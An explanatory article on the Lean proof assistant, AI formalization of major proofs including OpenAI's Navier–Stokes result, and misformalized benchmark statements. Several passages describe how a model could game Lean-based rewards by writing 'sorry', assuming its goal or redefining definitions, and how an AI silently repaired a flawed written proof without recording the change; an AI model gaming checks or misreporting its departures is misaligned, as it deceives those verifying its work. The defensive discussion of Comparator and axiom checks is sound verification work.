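The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom that the theorem depends on, including those used by the earlier theorems in its proof. For one small example in the manual, the reply is:

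```lean
'nextOdd' depends on axioms: [propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]
```

If a proof relied on an added axiom such as 2 = 3, the axiom's name would appear in Lean's list of the axioms the proof uses. A reader who finds an unfamiliar name there has to decide whether to accept that axiom.

Some unfamiliar axioms come from long calculations. The kernel calculates slowly, so a tactic called `native_decide` lets Lean run the calculation as an ordinary compiled program, for instance to confirm that the numbers from 1 to 1,000 add up to 500,500. Lean then records the answer as a new axiom. The result is probably right, but a reader who accepts it trusts Lean's whole compiler, a much larger program than the kernel.

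### The word "sorry"

Authors often want to state a theorem before they can prove it. In Lean, they can write `sorry` in place of any missing proof, even for a false statement such as 2 = 3. Lean shows a warning instead of an error, so the author can continue with the rest of the file and return to the proof later.

A theorem with `sorry` in place of its proof is also a convenient way to set a problem for an AI system. Axiom Math, whose model attempted the 2026 olympiad problems, has a checking tool called *verify_proof* that takes the theorem in this form along with the proof to check.

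Lean implements `sorry` with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. Lean's editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The check mark won't appear if the proof itself contains `sorry`, but it will appear if the proof uses an earlier theorem whose proof contains `sorry`. It will also appear if the earlier theorem's proof ended in an error, because Lean fills the gap with `sorryAx` and continues.

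The axiom list exposes both cases. In July 2025, Overreacted printed the list for Fermat's Last Theorem in a project that was still formalizing the proof. The main theorem looked finished, but the list included `sorryAx` because parts of the argument were missing. Anthropic completed a formalization of the theorem in September 2026, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

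### Why AI developers use Lean

Lean accepts or rejects a proof regardless of its style, whereas some AI graders at the olympiads may have given marks for style. Confident prose in the comments has no effect because comments are not passed to the kernel.

An unreliable checker given 20 wrong proofs has a good chance of accepting at least one. Because Lean reliably rejects invalid proofs, developers can generate as many attempts as their computing budget allows and keep any that pass. Suppose a model has only a 1% chance of writing a valid proof of a theorem. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is more than 99%, and Lean identifies it without human help.

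Developers can also train a model by rewarding it each time Lean accepts its proof. Lean responds quickly and shows what remains to be proved, so the model can try to repair a failed proof. Sebastian Ullrich, one of Lean's main developers, told the Simons Foundation that this immediate feedback is "a complete game changer" for students, who might otherwise wait a week for a marked exercise sheet.

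Lean's pass-or-fail result has drawbacks as a training signal. A proof with one small gap fails just as nonsense does, so a new model that never succeeds gets no indication of whether it is improving. Training also rewards tricks that pass. If a developer's software looked only for errors and ignored warnings, a model could earn its reward by writing `sorry`. If the software didn't check the axioms, the model could assume the theorem it was supposed to prove. Lean's manual distinguishes "honest" proofs from "malicious" ones and classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The label means that readers should check these proofs as if the AI might have tried to cheat, and doesn't imply that AI systems intend to.

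Mathematicians have started to rely on Lean's checks too. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had already formalized the result in Lean. Computational Complexity reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician working on related problems, made three results public with Lean proofs the same day. He held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished verifying it.

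### What acceptance means

Suppose that Lean has accepted a proof and the axiom list contains only the three standard axioms.

- The formal statement follows from its definitions and those axioms, provided that the kernel is right.
- The formal statement may still differ from the theorem that the author describes in words.
- An accompanying paper may still contain errors, because the kernel checks only the Lean code.
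- The result may be old or trivial, and there may be nobody who understands the proof. The kernel treats any two proofs of a statement as equal, however much more one of them explains.

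## Turning long proofs into Lean code

Lean's kernel applies the same checks to every step of a proof, however long, but somebody has to write the proof in Lean first. Mathematicians call this work formalization, and until recently it took specialists months or years for a single research result. The first very large formalization projects began because referees could not finish checking a proof or because its author had doubts about it.

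### The Kepler conjecture

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the way a grocer stacks oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998. Their proof combined a long mathematical text with three major pieces of computer code, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009). The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain of the proof but could not certify the computer calculations. The full proof did not appear in print until 2006.

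The longer a proof is, the harder it is to be certain that it is correct. If a proof has 5,000 steps and each one independently has a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof contains no mistake is 0.9999^5000, or about 61%. Referees usually concentrate on the few places where the difficulty must lie. They had little opportunity to do this with Hales's proof, because it ruled out a long list of potential counterexamples, and an error in ruling out any one of them could have let a real counterexample through.

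In January 2003, Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, and estimated that it might take twenty person-years. The name comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The team used HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants older than Lean. It first revised the written proof to prepare it for formalization, and the 2009 article on that revision ends with a list of errors in the original. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), a 2009 conference in Hanoi turned Flyspeck into a large international collaboration. The team finished in August 2014. Hales and his 21 co-authors thought that Flyspeck might have more lines of code than any other verification project.

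### The theorem Scholze wasn't sure of

Peter Scholze asked for a formal check of a proof that he had worked out almost entirely in his head. In July 2019 he spent a week proving a theorem central to condensed mathematics, a new foundation for topology that he was developing with Dustin Clausen. According to Quanta Magazine's *Proof Assistant Makes Jump to Big-League Math*, he did not write the proof down until November. The argument had so many interacting parts that he knew he might have missed something, and he thought the theorem might be his most important.

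A year later, Scholze asked Kevin Buzzard whether Lean could check his proof. Johan Commelin, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Freiburg, wanted to try, but he worried that he might spend two years on it and then hear from other mathematicians that they already knew the theorem was true because Scholze had proved it. At Commelin's request, Scholze published a post on December 5, 2020, explaining why the check mattered.

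About a dozen mathematicians contributed. Commelin posted pieces of the proof on Zulip, the Lean community's discussion site, and volunteers took the ones that suited their expertise. Bhavik Mehta, a graduate student, spent a week on one lemma from combinatorial geometry. Scholze answered questions throughout. On May 29, 2021, Lean accepted the part he had doubted most. Formalizing the rest of the theorem took until July 2022.

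### Blueprints

Both projects worked from a plan that divides the proof into small pieces. Hales published his as a book subtitled *A Blueprint for Formal Proofs*, and Lean users now call any such plan a blueprint. A blueprint lists every definition and lemma in the proof, along with the others it depends on.

Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime number makes a small example. Take any number n, multiply together all the numbers from 1 to n to get n! ("n factorial"), and add 1. Some prime p divides the result. If p were n or less, it would also divide n!, but no prime divides two neighbouring numbers. So p is larger than n. A blueprint could divide the argument like this:

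| Piece | Statement | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Lemma A | Every number greater than 1 has a prime divisor | The definition of a prime |
| Lemma B | Every number up to n divides n! | The definition of n! |
| Lemma C | No prime divides two neighbouring numbers | The definition of a prime |
| Theorem | For every n there is a prime larger than n | Lemmas A, B and C |

The team starts by writing the final theorem in Lean, as Commelin did. It looks in Mathlib for the definitions that the proof needs and writes any that are missing. Mathlib already has primes and factorials, but Commelin's team had to build much of the theory around Scholze's theorem. The team then states each lemma with `sorry` in place of its proof, and proves the theorem from the lemmas. Lean can check that the theorem follows from the lemmas before anyone has proved them. Lemmas A, B and C don't depend on one another, so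 three people can prove them at the same time. The work is complete when `sorryAx` no longer appears in the theorem's axiom list.

Some lemmas turn out to be unprovable as stated. Lemma B looks obvious, but this Lean version of it is false:

```lean
theorem divides_factorial (n d : Nat) (h : d ≤ n) :
    d ∣ n.factorial := by sorry
```

The symbol `∣` means "divides". Lean's natural numbers start at 0, which is certainly a number up to n, and 0 does not divide n!. The lemma needs the extra condition that d is greater than 0. With that condition, a theorem already in Mathlib proves it:

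```lean
theorem divides_factorial (n d : Nat) (h0 : 0 < d) (h : d ≤ n) :
    d ∣ n.factorial := Nat.dvd_factorial h0 h
```

Anyone who uses the lemma now has to show that d is greater than 0. That is easy in Euclid's proof, where d is a prime. In a research proof, the missing condition may not hold where the argument needs the lemma, in which case the failure has exposed a real gap.

### What an AI system does with a failed lemma

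Autoformalization is formalization by an AI system. People may write the blueprint and have the AI prove the lemmas, or give it a finished paper and have it do everything.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes the basic procedure. The AI starts with a formal statement of the theorem and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof, using the written proof as a guide, and revises it whenever Lean reports an error, until Lean accepts it. When a lemma fails, the AI can try other tactics, split the lemma into smaller ones, add a condition, or drop the written argument and find another. Any of these is acceptable, because the only test is whether Lean accepts the final theorem.

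Volunteers who got stuck on Scholze's proof could ask him for help. An AI system may instead repair the step itself, and Lean's check won't reveal the repair. Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this by giving GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and this factorization gives −1. Astra was instructed to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x + 1)(x − 1)².

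The theorem was true and Lean correctly accepted its formal proof, but this did not reveal the error in the written proof. A failed lemma exposes a gap in the written proof only if somebody records the failure. Anyone who wants to check a paper's argument as well as its theorem should have the AI list every place where it departed from the text.

### Sphere packing, zeta zeros and Fermat

In 2026 AI systems sharply cut the time needed to formalize proofs. One case was the proof of the densest sphere packings in 8 and 24 dimensions, part of the work for which Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal in 2022. People wrote the blueprint for the formal proof, and Gauss, an AI agent from the company Math, Inc., filled in the missing pieces. Live Science's *AI just verified a proof* reports that in dimension 8 Gauss took days to do work that the human contributors had expected to take them months. The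 months were only an estimate, and the days don't include the time people had already spent on the blueprint. The 24-dimensional case followed soon after.

In August, Anthropic announced a result about the Riemann zeta function. The Riemann Hypothesis says that certain zeros of this function all lie on one line, and a Lean proof of it appeared in November. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of these zeros are on the line. An unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2% after Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked it to try to prove the hypothesis.

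AI subagents reviewed the proof, looked for counterexamples and searched 54 papers for earlier versions of the result. Two of Anthropic's own mathematicians studied the paper, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined it at short notice. Meanwhile, Claude worked with another Anthropic employee, Eric Easley, on a Lean formalization. It passed Comparator, a tool that checks that a Lean proof establishes exactly a trusted formal statement and uses only permitted axioms. Anthropic then replaced Claude's paper on August 13 with a version that has a clearer proof and more historical context.

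Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem followed in September. Buzzard's project to formalize the theorem had begun in 2024 with five years of funding. Its first, more modest aim was to reduce the theorem to results that mathematicians had established by the end of the 1980s.

| Theorem | Who or what did the formalization | Time or date |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Hales and a large international team | January 2003 to August 2014 |
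| Scholze's theorem | About a dozen mathematicians | Under six months for the doubtful part, about 19 months in all |
| Sphere packing in dimensions 8 and 24 | People wrote the blueprint, Gauss filled in the proofs | Days for Gauss's part in dimension 8 |
| Zeros of the zeta function | Claude and one Anthropic employee | Announced in August 2026 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude | Reported in September 2026 |
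| Navier–Stokes blowup | GPT-6 Astra | 17 hours |

The times are not directly comparable. Hales's team had to verify large computations as well as a written proof, and had to build much of its own library. Later projects could use everything volunteers had added to Mathlib in the meantime. Even so, the last row is remarkable, because the written proof was about 166 pages long.

### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

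The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or its speed can become infinite. The official problem has four versions. Statements A and B say that the flow always stays smooth, in unlimited space or in one that repeats periodically. Statements C and D say that it can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force.

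On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of statements C and D of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents, running on an unreleased model, found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that finding the proof cost $6 million to $10 million. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University alleged that OpenAI had adopted the method he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were using, which OpenAI denied.

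Because the problem allows a force, a mathematician can choose the motion first, put it into the equations, and take whatever is left over as the force. This is hard because the force must stay smooth even at the moment when the speed becomes infinite, so several terms that grow without limit have to cancel almost perfectly.

OpenAI's motion is a spinning column of fluid that shrinks as it speeds up. When a time s remains before the breakdown, the column's width is roughly √s and its speed roughly 1/√s. At s = 1/10,000, it is about 100 times narrower and 100 times faster than at s = 1, and its volume is about a million times smaller. Kinetic energy is proportional to volume times speed squared, so it falls to about a hundredth of its value at s = 1. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite. The exact exponents differ slightly, so the column becomes longer relative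 to its width as it shrinks.

The column alone leaves an error that is far too large to be a smooth force. OpenAI's proof cancels it by adding pulses, which are small patches of rapid oscillation in a ring around the axis. The column's motion first amplifies each pulse, and viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) then damps it. On average, the pulses carry just enough momentum to make up for the error. They leave smaller errors, which further rounds of corrections reduce. The remaining error fades to zero so quickly near the breakdown that it is a smooth force.

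Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's agents and Buckmaster's team both relied heavily on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. That earlier work produced breakdowns by combining infinitely many layers of flow, but the forces it required were not smooth enough for the prize problem.

*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), on John D. Cook's blog, estimates that formalizing the 166 pages by hand would take 132,800 hours. That is 800 hours a page, twenty times its rule of thumb for a textbook. It is also nearly 8,000 times the 17 hours AI took, but this ratio means little because many copies of a model can work at once. Money is a better comparison. One reader's comment on the post puts the computing cost at one or two million dollars, while the human work would cost about 13 million at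 an assumed 100 dollars an hour. On these very rough figures, AI made the formalization roughly 7 to 13 times cheaper.

### Running the files

OpenAI published the Lean code along with the paper. According to their description, the files in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* contain formal proofs of C and D for every positive viscosity. The description also explains how to build the files and check the proofs with Comparator, which anyone with a suitable computer can do without knowing any fluid dynamics.

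Outsiders checked the code within two weeks. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that it compiled as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree that the result was correct. Compiling alone does not show that a proof is complete, since a file that uses `sorry` in place of a missing proof also compiles, but Comparator rejects such a file.

Lean accepted the proof well before any conventional check. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026), which reuses some of OpenAI's variables for a different flow, notes that no referee had independently verified the proof as of September 12. By then, mathematicians were fairly sure the theorem was true, but few of them could follow the paper proving it.

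### Where the code and the paper differ

Bastounis and colleagues compared passages of the paper with the corresponding Lean code. In two places the code proves something different.

One difference between the paper and the Lean code is in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The lemma concerns the equation Nφ = F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. F is a known smooth function, φ is the unknown, and N takes the derivative in one fixed direction. The estimate limits the size of φ and its derivatives. The paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F to control the first m derivatives of φ, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5.

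Either m + 4 or m + 5 bounded derivatives of F are enough to bound m derivatives of the solution. A smooth function on a two-dimensional torus is a sum of waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves of frequency k have a height of at most about 1/k^(m+4). Taking m derivatives multiplies the height by about k^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by at most about k, which leaves at most about 1/k³. The sum over all waves is finite if the power is greater than 2, so 1/k³ is small enough. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets 1/k⁴. All the functions involved have derivatives of every order, so they always meet this stronger requirement, and Lean has checked that the main theorem follows.

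The other difference is in Lemma 10.5. Statement C says that no smooth solution with finite energy exists for all time, so the proof must rule out every such solution. Lemma 10.5 does this by showing that any other solution with the same force and starting point would have to be identical to the one that breaks down. One step in its proof bounds the effect of pressure far from the centre. For this step, the paper cites a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation used to recover the pressure from the velocity. The Lean proof instead gets a different bound from a simpler property of the Riesz transform, which follows easily from splitting functions into waves. It probably avoids the cited theorem because formalizing it would have been laborious.

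Bastounis and colleagues call these differences mistranslations and conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They don't claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. "Mistranslation" is a harsh word, since OpenAI describes the files as formalizations of the paper's results, not its arguments. But Bastounis and colleagues are right that the paper needs review, because a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another proof cannot rely on the Lean code for it and has to check the paper.

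### Reading the paper

Two weeks after the announcement, the mathematicians who spoke to NPR had learned very little from the paper. Gómez-Serrano said it was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard of the University of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Buckmaster called it terribly written, and Quanta Magazine quotes him describing one of his own three papers with Alpöge as "AI slop". He and Alpöge had a Lean-verified proof of their result on the related Euler equations by August 22, and were still working on a more elegant text when they decided to publish early.

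Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University in Shanghai have done the most thorough reading so far. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (Lei and Ren, 2026) appeared in September and rewrites the construction of the shrinking column. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) followed in November and covers the pulses and the corrections. The two parts total more than 280 pages, over 100 more than OpenAI's paper. Lei and Ren call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematical contribution.

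They introduced a new linear model to explain the innermost part of the column, where OpenAI's account was harder to follow. They also simplified the corrections by recalculating the pressure once, at the end of each round, instead of several times within it as OpenAI's proof does. People who can simplify a proof have usually understood it, so this is good evidence that the method works as the paper describes. However, their version is the work of two people, and other specialists have yet to referee it. Their main theorem also covers only the solution that breaks down, while the Lean code also rules out every other solution.

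Other specialists have begun to build on the result. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026) proves that flows of the same general kind stay smooth if the force is analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness, under which the force's values in any small region determine it everywhere. OpenAI's force is smooth but not analytic, so the two results are compatible. The theorem doesn't confirm OpenAI's proof, because it assumes the main properties that OpenAI reported. But it shows that the breakdown depends on the kind of force the problem allows, which the Lean code couldn't show.

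### Code that nobody wants to reuse

Machine-written Lean has been criticized as bulky and hard to reuse, and OpenAI's files give some support to this. The paper proves the estimate in Lemma 8.6 in a few sentences. The closest Lean theorem starts on line 1,059 of its file, although the file proves other things too. Bastounis and colleagues found variants of that estimate in other theorems, and a pressure bound that Lean checks but the main theorem doesn't appear to use.

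Formal mathematics grows by reusing earlier work. Scholze's volunteers could work quickly because Mathlib's contributors had written general definitions and lemmas with future projects in mind. Buzzard told Live Science that most of modern mathematics still hasn't been translated into formal libraries, so AI systems don't yet have the concepts they need. Code written for a single theorem may do little to fill that gap. One Lean user commenting on the Fermat formalization said it takes a lot of human input to get Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to write code good enough for a shared library. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization doesn't encourage such code either, since it accepts any correct proof that passes Comparator and, according to its introduction, does not try to measure whether code is readable or reusable.

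A Lean proof written to settle whether a theorem is true doesn't have to be elegant, because nobody needs to read it to rely on it. Commenters on the Fermat formalization recalled Buzzard saying many times that he wouldn't care how long or ugly a formal proof of that theorem was. A working proof is also a safe starting point for a better one. An AI system or a person can shorten it, merge duplicate lemmas and delete unused ones, and Lean can check after every change whether the theorem still has a proof.

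That reply is convincing for proofs but weaker for definitions. Lean can check that a shorter proof still proves the same statement, but not whether a new definition is the one later projects will need. Mathlib's contributors make that judgment by reviewing one another's code, and they have no more spare time than journal referees.

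## Does the formal statement say what was claimed?

A wrong definition changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and Lean can't detect the mistake. Lean's kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement, so a person has to judge whether that statement is the theorem the author claimed. Researchers call a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem a misformalization.

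### The Collatz conjecture at zero

The Collatz conjecture is about a simple rule: halve a number if it is even, and triple it and add 1 if it is odd. Starting from 6, repeating the rule gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1. Here is a natural first attempt to state it in Lean:

```lean
def collatz (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

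theorem collatz_conjecture (n : Nat) :
    ∃ k, collatz^[k] n = 1 := by sorry
```

The first two lines define the rule, where `n % 2` is the remainder when n is divided by 2. The theorem claims that for every n there is a number k such that applying the rule k times to n gives 1.

This statement is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0. Zero is even and half of it is 0, so the sequence from 0 stays at 0 forever. Lean will accept a short proof of the opposite statement:

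```lean
theorem collatz_fails : ¬ ∀ n : Nat, ∃ k, collatz^[k] n = 1 := by
  intro h
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h 0
  have h0 : collatz^[k] 0 = 0 := Function.iterate_fixed rfl k
  omega
```

The proof assumes the conjecture, applies it to 0, and gets a k for which k steps from 0 lead to 1. The `have` line proves that any number of steps from 0 leads to 0. The last tactic derives a contradiction from these two facts. Every step is valid, but the proof does not disprove the Collatz conjecture, because the theorem is missing the condition `(hn : 0 < n)`.

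A claimed proof of the Collatz conjecture, only about 140 lines long, contained this mistake in July 2025. Sweeney (2025) asked other Lean users about it in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, and within six minutes one of them noticed that the statement didn't exclude zero, so it couldn't be proved. The code also didn't compile, and one of its steps required 2 to be at most 3/2. A Collatz "disproof" in July 2026 raised the separate question of whether the checker itself could accept an invalid proof.

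### Conventions that surprise mathematicians

A formal statement can also mislead where an expression has no value in ordinary mathematics, such as 2/0. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, explain that functions undefined at some inputs are inconvenient to work with in a proof assistant, so programmers assign an arbitrary "junk value" at those inputs. In Lean, subtracting or dividing natural numbers also has to give a natural number.

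| Expression | Usual value | Value in Lean | A claim that the convention spoils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − 3, in natural numbers | −1 | 0 | (a − b) + b = a fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3 |
| 1/2, in natural numbers | 0.5 | 0 | (1/2) × 2 = 1 fails, because the left side is 0 |
| 2/0 | None | 0 | "No x satisfies 2/x = 0" fails at x = 0 |
| √(−1), in real numbers | None | 0 | "√x = 0 only if x = 0" fails at x = −1 |

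These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent. Mathlib's theorem that (a/b) × b = a, for example, requires b to be nonzero. The danger is that someone writing a new statement may forget such a condition, and Lean gives no warning.

### A correct-looking theorem on a wrong definition

Readers tend to check the theorem and skim the definitions above it. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a public collection of Lean statements that mostly come from research mathematics, once defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every i. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper on the collection, explains that a polynomial in Mathlib has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even. No polynomial met the definition, not even 1 + x, so any theorem that began "for every polynomial with odd coefficients" would have been true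 whatever came next. The maintainers corrected the definition to cover only the powers up to the degree.

A file of Lean problem statements from the American Institute of Mathematics appears to contain a similar slip. One problem concerns a sequence that starts at 2, where each later term is the largest prime factor of 1 plus the product of all the earlier terms. This gives 2, 3, 7, 43 and so on. The comment above the code describes the sequence correctly, but the code adds 1 twice, so the second term is 2, the largest prime factor of 4, instead of 3. The theorem below it, that the sequence misses infinitely many primes, looks right but is about a different sequence. Another statement in the file requires a constant C greater than C, presumably a typo for "greater than 0", which makes it unprovable.

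A short test stating that the second term is 3 would catch the faulty sequence, because Lean can't prove it. Formal Conjectures asks contributors to add such tests to any new definition. Tests and basic facts about definitions make up 36% of its 7,559 statements.

### How often formal statements are wrong

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, used software to look for errors in five collections of Lean problems that developers use to test AI provers. The software checked 13 versions of these collections, about 10,000 problems in all, and flagged 4,833 possible faults, including 1,518 possible divisions by zero and 796 subtractions of natural numbers whose results might be cut off at 0. Most of these are unconfirmed. The software proved that something was wrong in 398 cases, for example by finding a counterexample, but half of those were uses of unproved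 axioms in a single collection. The versions also overlap, so the totals don't give an error rate.

Misformalizations can raise or lower an AI system's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 faulty statements and tested two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, which were unprovable. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two. In another collection, the faulty statements were easier than the intended problems, and correcting them lowered the scores.

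The best figure for research mathematics comes from Formal Conjectures. Its maintainers audited 100 randomly chosen statements, excluding open problems, and found 14 that didn't match their source. Seven of these differed slightly but were at least as hard as intended, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. The maintainers call 14% a lower bound. Half of the sample consisted of tests, textbook results and basic facts, which are usually easier to state than research problems, so the rate for research problems may well be higher.

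The maintainers have also sorted the 291 misformalizations that they have fixed so far.

| Cause | Number fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket in the wrong place |
| Misunderstanding of Lean's types or operations | 103 | Forgetting that 0 is a natural number |
| Inaccurate translation | 140 | Leaving out a condition that the source includes |
| Unstated convention in the source | 23 | The source means "for all large enough N" but doesn't say so |
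| Mistake that crept in as others repeated the problem | 15 | "At most" becomes "equal to" |
| Mathematical mistake in the source | 1 | Erdős problem 728 |

The first three rows cover 252 cases (87%) in which the source was accurate and the person or AI system that wrote the Lean code made a mistake. The other errors are harder to find because the code may match the source.

The risk of formalizing a claim incorrectly also depends on the subject. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI on conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, describes the risk as relatively low there because the statements mostly use elementary operations instead of long chains of definitions. But the Collatz conjecture is also that kind of statement, and its first Lean version was wrong.

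AI can help find the errors. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for mismatches in 92 problems, it caught 91% of the known errors, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms. The warnings are useful for deciding which statements an expert should read first. Google DeepMind also has its own provers regularly try to prove and disprove the statements in Formal Conjectures. Most of the successes turn out to be due to misformalized statements, so a surprisingly easy proof of an open problem is a reason to reread the statement.

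### Erdős problems with loose wording

At the end of November 2025, Harmonic's Aristotle proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124, a question about writing large numbers as sums of powers. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether the proof was a big deal. Buzzard replied that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the Lean statement was correct.

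Bloom then explained that Erdős had posed two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and Aristotle's proof appeared to have no bearing on it. The easier one is in two obscure problem collections from 1997, where Erdős might have miswritten the problem, Bloom speculated. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Tao as saying that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, and that without it the answer follows from a known result.

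Ammanamanchi and colleagues call this a misformalization, but Bloom considered the Lean statement a correct version of a problem Erdős had asked. The fault was in the wording it was translated from, so even a perfect translation would have reproduced it.

Problem 728 shows how easily a hard problem can become trivial. Given constants C and ε, the problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, with a + b > n + C log n and both a and b larger than εn.

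As written, the problem has an easy solution whenever ε is less than 1. If a and b both equal n, then a + b − n is also n, so both products are n! × n! and one divides the other. The sum a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than C log n once n is large enough. This solution doesn't answer the question Erdős had in mind. The corrected version says that ε is small and also requires a + b to exceed n by less than C′ log n, for some larger constant C′. That rules out the easy solution, because n is far larger than C′ log n for large n. Bloom regularly clarifies the wording on his site when people find problems like this.

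### Isolating and reviewing the statement

To find out what a Lean proof establishes, a reviewer needs to read only the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Some Lean files are too long for anyone to compare in full with a theorem stated in words. In July 2026, for example, someone submitted a 1.2-million-line proof that Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false, according to the *About* page of Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops Lean.

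The first step is therefore to put those into a separate short file, which Lean users call a challenge file. For the Collatz conjecture, this is the whole file:

```lean
import Mathlib

def collatz (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n % 2 = 0 then n / 2 else 3 * n + 1

theorem collatz_conjecture (n : Nat) (hn : 0 < n) :
    ∃ k, collatz^[k] n = 1 := by sorry
```

The file containing the formal statement imports only Mathlib, whose definitions many people have already reviewed and used. If it imported the solver's own files, a reviewer would have to read those as well.

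Experts then review the file. At Formal Conjectures, every contribution needs approval from people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. They check that no condition is missing, that the statement handles the smallest cases correctly, and that each new definition passes its tests. They also check how strong the statement is. One project on Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, proves that the number of unit distances among n points can exceed n^(1 + C/log log n) for every constant C. This contradicts Erdős's conjecture exactly as he wrote it in 1946. The version on Lean's public leaderboard requires a stronger result, with an exponent that exceeds 1 by a fixed amount. Both theorems disprove the conjecture, so a reader can't tell from the word "disproof" alone which one a Lean file contains.

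### How Comparator works

Once reviewers trust the challenge file, Comparator matches the proof against it. The Lean FRO launched this tool in June 2026. The user gives it the challenge file, the solution file, the name of the theorem and a list of permitted axioms. Reservoir's *Comparator* describes what happens next:

1. Comparator builds the challenge and the solution separately, each in a sandbox, which limits the files that a program can change.
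2. It exports the contents of both in a form it can compare.
3. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition that the statement uses, are the same in both.
4. It checks that the proof uses no axioms except the permitted ones, normally Lean's three standard axioms.
5. It runs the solution through the kernel again. The user can also have an independent checker called nanoda do the same.

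The third step catches solutions that change a definition the theorem relies on. For example, a solution could define `collatz n` as 1 for every n and then prove `collatz_conjecture` in one line. The theorem statement would look the same, but Comparator would reject the solution because its definition of `collatz` differs from the original.

Comparator can't check whether a challenge states the intended problem. If a challenge file for disproving the Collatz conjecture left out `0 < n`, Comparator would accept the short proof that uses the sequence from 0. Comparator is also not enough by itself when a challenge leaves a blank for the solver to fill in. For example, a challenge might require a statement called `ChallengeSolution` and a proof that it is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The solver is meant to supply "true" or "false", but could define `ChallengeSolution` as the Riemann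 Hypothesis itself, and Comparator would accept the trivial proof. Its developers therefore require an additional human check of any such answer.

### Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis

A challenge file for the Riemann Hypothesis needs no definitions of its own, because Mathlib already contains the statement:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
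    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if s is a zero of the zeta function |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even integer |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1 |
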